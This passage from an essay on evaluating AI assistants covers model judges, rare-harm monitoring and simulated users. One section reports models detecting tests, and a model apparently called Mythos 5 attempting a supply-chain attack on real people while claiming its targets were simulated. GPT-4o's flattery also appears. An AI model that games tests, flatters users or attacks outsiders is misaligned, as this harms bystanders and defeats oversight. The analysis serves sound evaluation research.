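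The clinicians disagreed with each other on 13 of the 50 answers, so how lenient the judges were depends partly on whose standard is right. The sample was also small, and some of its questions were poor. The 50 answers came from only 33 shortened messages, of which 14 could still be answered safely and seven asked for a rewrite or an administrative task. After the unsuitable cases were removed, leaving 28 answers, the gap between the judges' average pass rate and the human consensus grew from 21 to 29 percentage points. However, Afrasyab both selected the remaining cases and contributed to the consensus.

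A judge in a study of counselling appears to have done much better. In *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026), one model played a client and another a counsellor. GPT-4o-mini scored the counsellor's replies for harm from 1 to 5, with 2 or more counted as harmful. In a check on about 90 dialogues, it flagged 91.5% to 95.2% of those the experts considered harmful, depending on whether the reference was one expert, the other or both together. But its agreement with the experts, corrected for chance, was only 0.33 to 0.39 (kappa).

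When nearly everything in a sample is harmful, a judge can catch most of the harm by flagging nearly everything, but its kappa will stay low. The published percentages show this pattern. One expert called 82 of 91 dialogues harmful, and the judge flagged 75 of those, but it also flagged five of the nine the expert called harmless. The other expert called 23 of 90 dialogues harmless, and the judge flagged 14 of them.

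The choice of judge also mattered a great deal. Lee and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judge the counsellors' replies again, and it agreed with GPT-4o-mini on whether a reply was harmful only 41% to 62% of the time, depending on which model had played the counsellor.

The medical judges missed too many harmful answers, and the counselling judge flagged too many harmless ones. An evaluator needs to know both error rates, which requires experts to label enough harmful and harmless answers to measure each. More concrete criteria may help. In *PSYCHOSAFE* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026), the best of three judges agreed with two human raters at kappas of 0.57 and 0.61 on 50 replies to messages about subjects such as suicide and drugs. The criteria included whether a reply referred the user to outside help, which is easier to check than whether it did subtle harm. The researchers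 used this agreement to choose a judge and do not claim that it is as reliable as a person.

### Finding one harmful conversation in ten thousand

A developer that monitors real use sees a different mix of conversations, because almost all of them are harmless. Suppose an assistant has a million conversations and 100 of them do serious harm. Suppose also that a judge catches 93% of the harmful ones, about the rate in the counselling study, and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

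| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 93 | 7 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,092 | 989,908 | 1,000,000 |

For every flagged conversation that is harmful, about 108 are false alarms. Reading all the flagged conversations would take about 336 hours at two minutes each. Reviewers who see so many false alarms can easily start dismissing flags without reading them properly.

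A random check is very unlikely to find any of the seven missed conversations. People who read 1,000 unflagged conversations at random have about a 0.7% chance of seeing even one of them, and they would have to read about 345,000 for a 95% chance. If they find no harm in the 1,000, up to about 0.3% of the unflagged conversations, or nearly 3,000, could still be harmful at the 95% confidence level. A random check of this size can therefore show that a judge is missing a lot of harm, but it can't establish that the judge is missing very little.

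The true false-alarm rate may be higher than the assumed 1%. GPT-4o-mini flagged more than half of the counselling dialogues that experts called harmless, though these came from deliberate attempts to provoke harm. It would presumably flag far fewer ordinary conversations, such as those about recipes. At a rate of 5%, there would be about 50,000 false alarms.

A second judge could check the flags to reduce the number of conversations people have to read. If it kept 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the false alarms, people would have about 584 conversations to read, of which 84 would be harmful. This assumes the second judge's mistakes are unrelated to the first's, which is optimistic for two language models.

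Concentrating on risky subjects may work better. Suppose 80 of the 100 harmful conversations are among the 20,000 about medicines or mental health. The original judge would flag about 74 of those 80, along with about 199 harmless conversations, so more than a quarter of the flagged conversations would be harmful. The developer would still need to check some conversations on other subjects at random, because the other 20 harmful conversations would be on subjects nobody had thought to watch.

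Staged release is poorly suited to harms this rare. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, a trial of 10,000 conversations would have a 37% chance of containing no harmful ones, and if it did contain one, somebody would still have to notice it. Staged release works better for problems that affect many conversations, such as GPT-4o's flattery, which became obvious within two days of full release. But even rare harms can affect many people. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to an OpenAI estimate that Georgetown Law cites. If one user in 10,000 had a harmful conversation each week, that would be 50,000 people.

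### Real users and simulated ones

Test questions usually contain the information needed to answer them, as the warfarin question does. A real user with a sore back may ask only which painkiller to take, and a safe assistant would then have to ask about other medicines.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), an Oxford-led study by Bean, Payne and colleagues, measured how much such differences matter. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or whatever source they would normally use.

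When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. Neither result was better than the control group's. People often left out important details, and when a model suggested several conditions, they did not always pick the right one. Small differences in wording also affected the advice. Two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and a model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

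The researchers also replaced the people with simulated users, played by a language model, which named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. The simulation would therefore have shown at best a little over half of the fall from 94.9%, and it did not reliably predict where real people would fail. A model playing a patient probably describes its symptoms more completely than a worried person does, and it may be better at finding the important point in a long answer. This is a serious limitation for Petri, Bloom and other tools in which a model plays the user.

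The participants were acting out scenarios, so they may have been less careful and less frightened than people who were actually ill. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. But the gap is large enough that developers should measure it in their own assistants before assuming newer models have closed it.

Such a study could be small and still detect a failure of this size. If 100 people each tried one scenario and 35% succeeded, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points, small enough to distinguish 35% from 95%. A small trial could not compare many kinds of user, but it would measure what people decided to do after reading the answer, which rating the answer alone cannot do.

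### Harm that builds up over a conversation

Some harm is hard to see in any single reply. In one example from Lee and colleagues, a client says that her partner reads her messages, and later that he is now checking her location. The counsellor wonders whether noticing these things so often might be part of a pattern in how she experiences the relationship. The reply sounds thoughtful, but it encourages her to doubt an accurate observation. Experts disagreed most about cases like this, in which the counsellor subtly goes along with a harmful line of thought.

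The researchers searched for failures using a single turn and using multiple turns, to find out how much the results depend on conversation. The table shows how often the judge rated the result harmful in each case.

| Model playing the counsellor | Conversations of up to 10 turns | Without multiple turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 97.8% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.6% | 14.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.0% | 16.0% |

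A model played the client and tried to draw out harmful replies, with up to five rounds of refinement if it failed, so these figures do not estimate how often a real client would come to harm. Repeated attempts also make a false alarm more likely. A judge that wrongly flagged half of all harmless conversations would flag at least one of five harmless attempts 97% of the time, assuming its errors were unrelated. The actual judge was clearly more selective than that on single exchanges with Llama and Gemini, so the fall probably reflects a real difference, but its size is uncertain.

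IBM's *Beyond the leaderboard* quotes the language researcher Maarten Sap, who argues that evaluators should test the user and the AI together because failures appear over several turns. By this argument, people reading transcripts should judge whole conversations. A rater who sees one reply at a time would have no reason to object to many of the replies that pleased GPT-4o's users.

Even a whole conversation may be too short to reveal some harms. OpenAI admitted that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A developer could wait a few weeks before asking volunteers whether the advice they followed had helped, since they could judge it better by then. People who came to serious harm might be the least likely to reply, so experts would still need to review long conversations.

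### Assistants that suspect a test

Even tests with realistic users may miss a fault if the assistant recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic tried to reduce this problem in Petri. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional.

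A model that suspects it is being tested won't necessarily behave differently. How often it suspects this during tests should also be compared with how often it does in ordinary use. If a model suspected a test in 95% of tests and 90% of real conversations, its suspicion would barely distinguish the two, and test results might still be a fair guide to its behaviour. If it suspected a test in 95% of tests but only 5% of real conversations, good test results would be much less reassuring.

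Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, because a model that uses this excuse in a test may make the same mistake outside one. They examined an incident during a cybersecurity test at the UK's AI Security Institute. Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which compromises software that other people rely on, against real people who had nothing to do with the test. In simulated repeats, it often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

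Monitoring real use is the best way to deal with test awareness, since it doesn't depend on making a test look real. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses test awareness in connection with fixed tests, which it supplements with monitoring during training and internal use, simulations of deployment, and auditors' attempts to provoke failures. However, several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, according to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Monitors typically read an AI agent's reasoning as well as its actions, so they depend on that reasoning being a fair guide to what the agent will do.

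Most of this evidence is about agents in elaborate scenarios. Test awareness is probably a smaller problem for short medical questions, because a developer can use messages copied from real users or written to look exactly like theirs.

### Testing for a particular use

Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute compares evaluation to drug trials and thinks the industry has relied too heavily on general benchmarks. She wants evaluations for the different ways people use AI in daily life, and questions what a benchmark can measure if nobody has specified what the AI will be used for.

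The GPT-4o case supports her. OpenAI said that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. An evaluation built around people seeking such advice would have been more likely to reveal the flattery than tests of mathematics and coding. The medical studies support her too, because a model's score on complete questions was a poor guide to how well people could use it when they described symptoms in their own words.

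But unlike a drug, a general assistant has no label stating what it is for, and users keep finding new purposes for it after release. Specific tests would cover only the uses a developer knew about. A general test for flattery might have caught the fault in several uses, including ones nobody had listed. A sensible evaluation would therefore include both kinds of test.

The practical objection to testing each use separately is the amount of human labeling. Estimating one pass rate to within 3 points takes about 800 human labels, so fifty uses would take 40,000, though a fairly good model judge could halve that. In Notre Dame's *Can we trust AI to judge*, the IBM researcher Werner Geyer also says that human evaluation doesn't scale and that existing benchmarks are not specific to a use. He says tools built around model judges can make people's work easier without removing people from the process.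 Such tools are a good way to reduce the labeling, provided that experts check the judge separately for each use. A judge that reliably assesses travel advice could still miss most of the unsafe medical answers that clinicians would reject.

West's comparison also suggests collecting reports of harm after an assistant is released. Drug regulators do this for medicines on sale because trials are too small to reveal rare side effects, and incident reports can do the same for assistants. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o, which Willison compares to an engineer's report on a service outage, let other developers check whether they had the same gaps. A developer can turn a reported conversation into new test cases and, where its privacy rules allow, search past conversations for others like it.

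Incident reports can't show how common a harm is, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported. They also depend on somebody recognising the harm and its cause. A person who takes ibuprofen with warfarin on an assistant's advice and is later treated for bleeding may never connect the bleeding to the advice. The hospital would be more likely to find the connection if it asked patients where they got their advice and had somewhere to report the answer.
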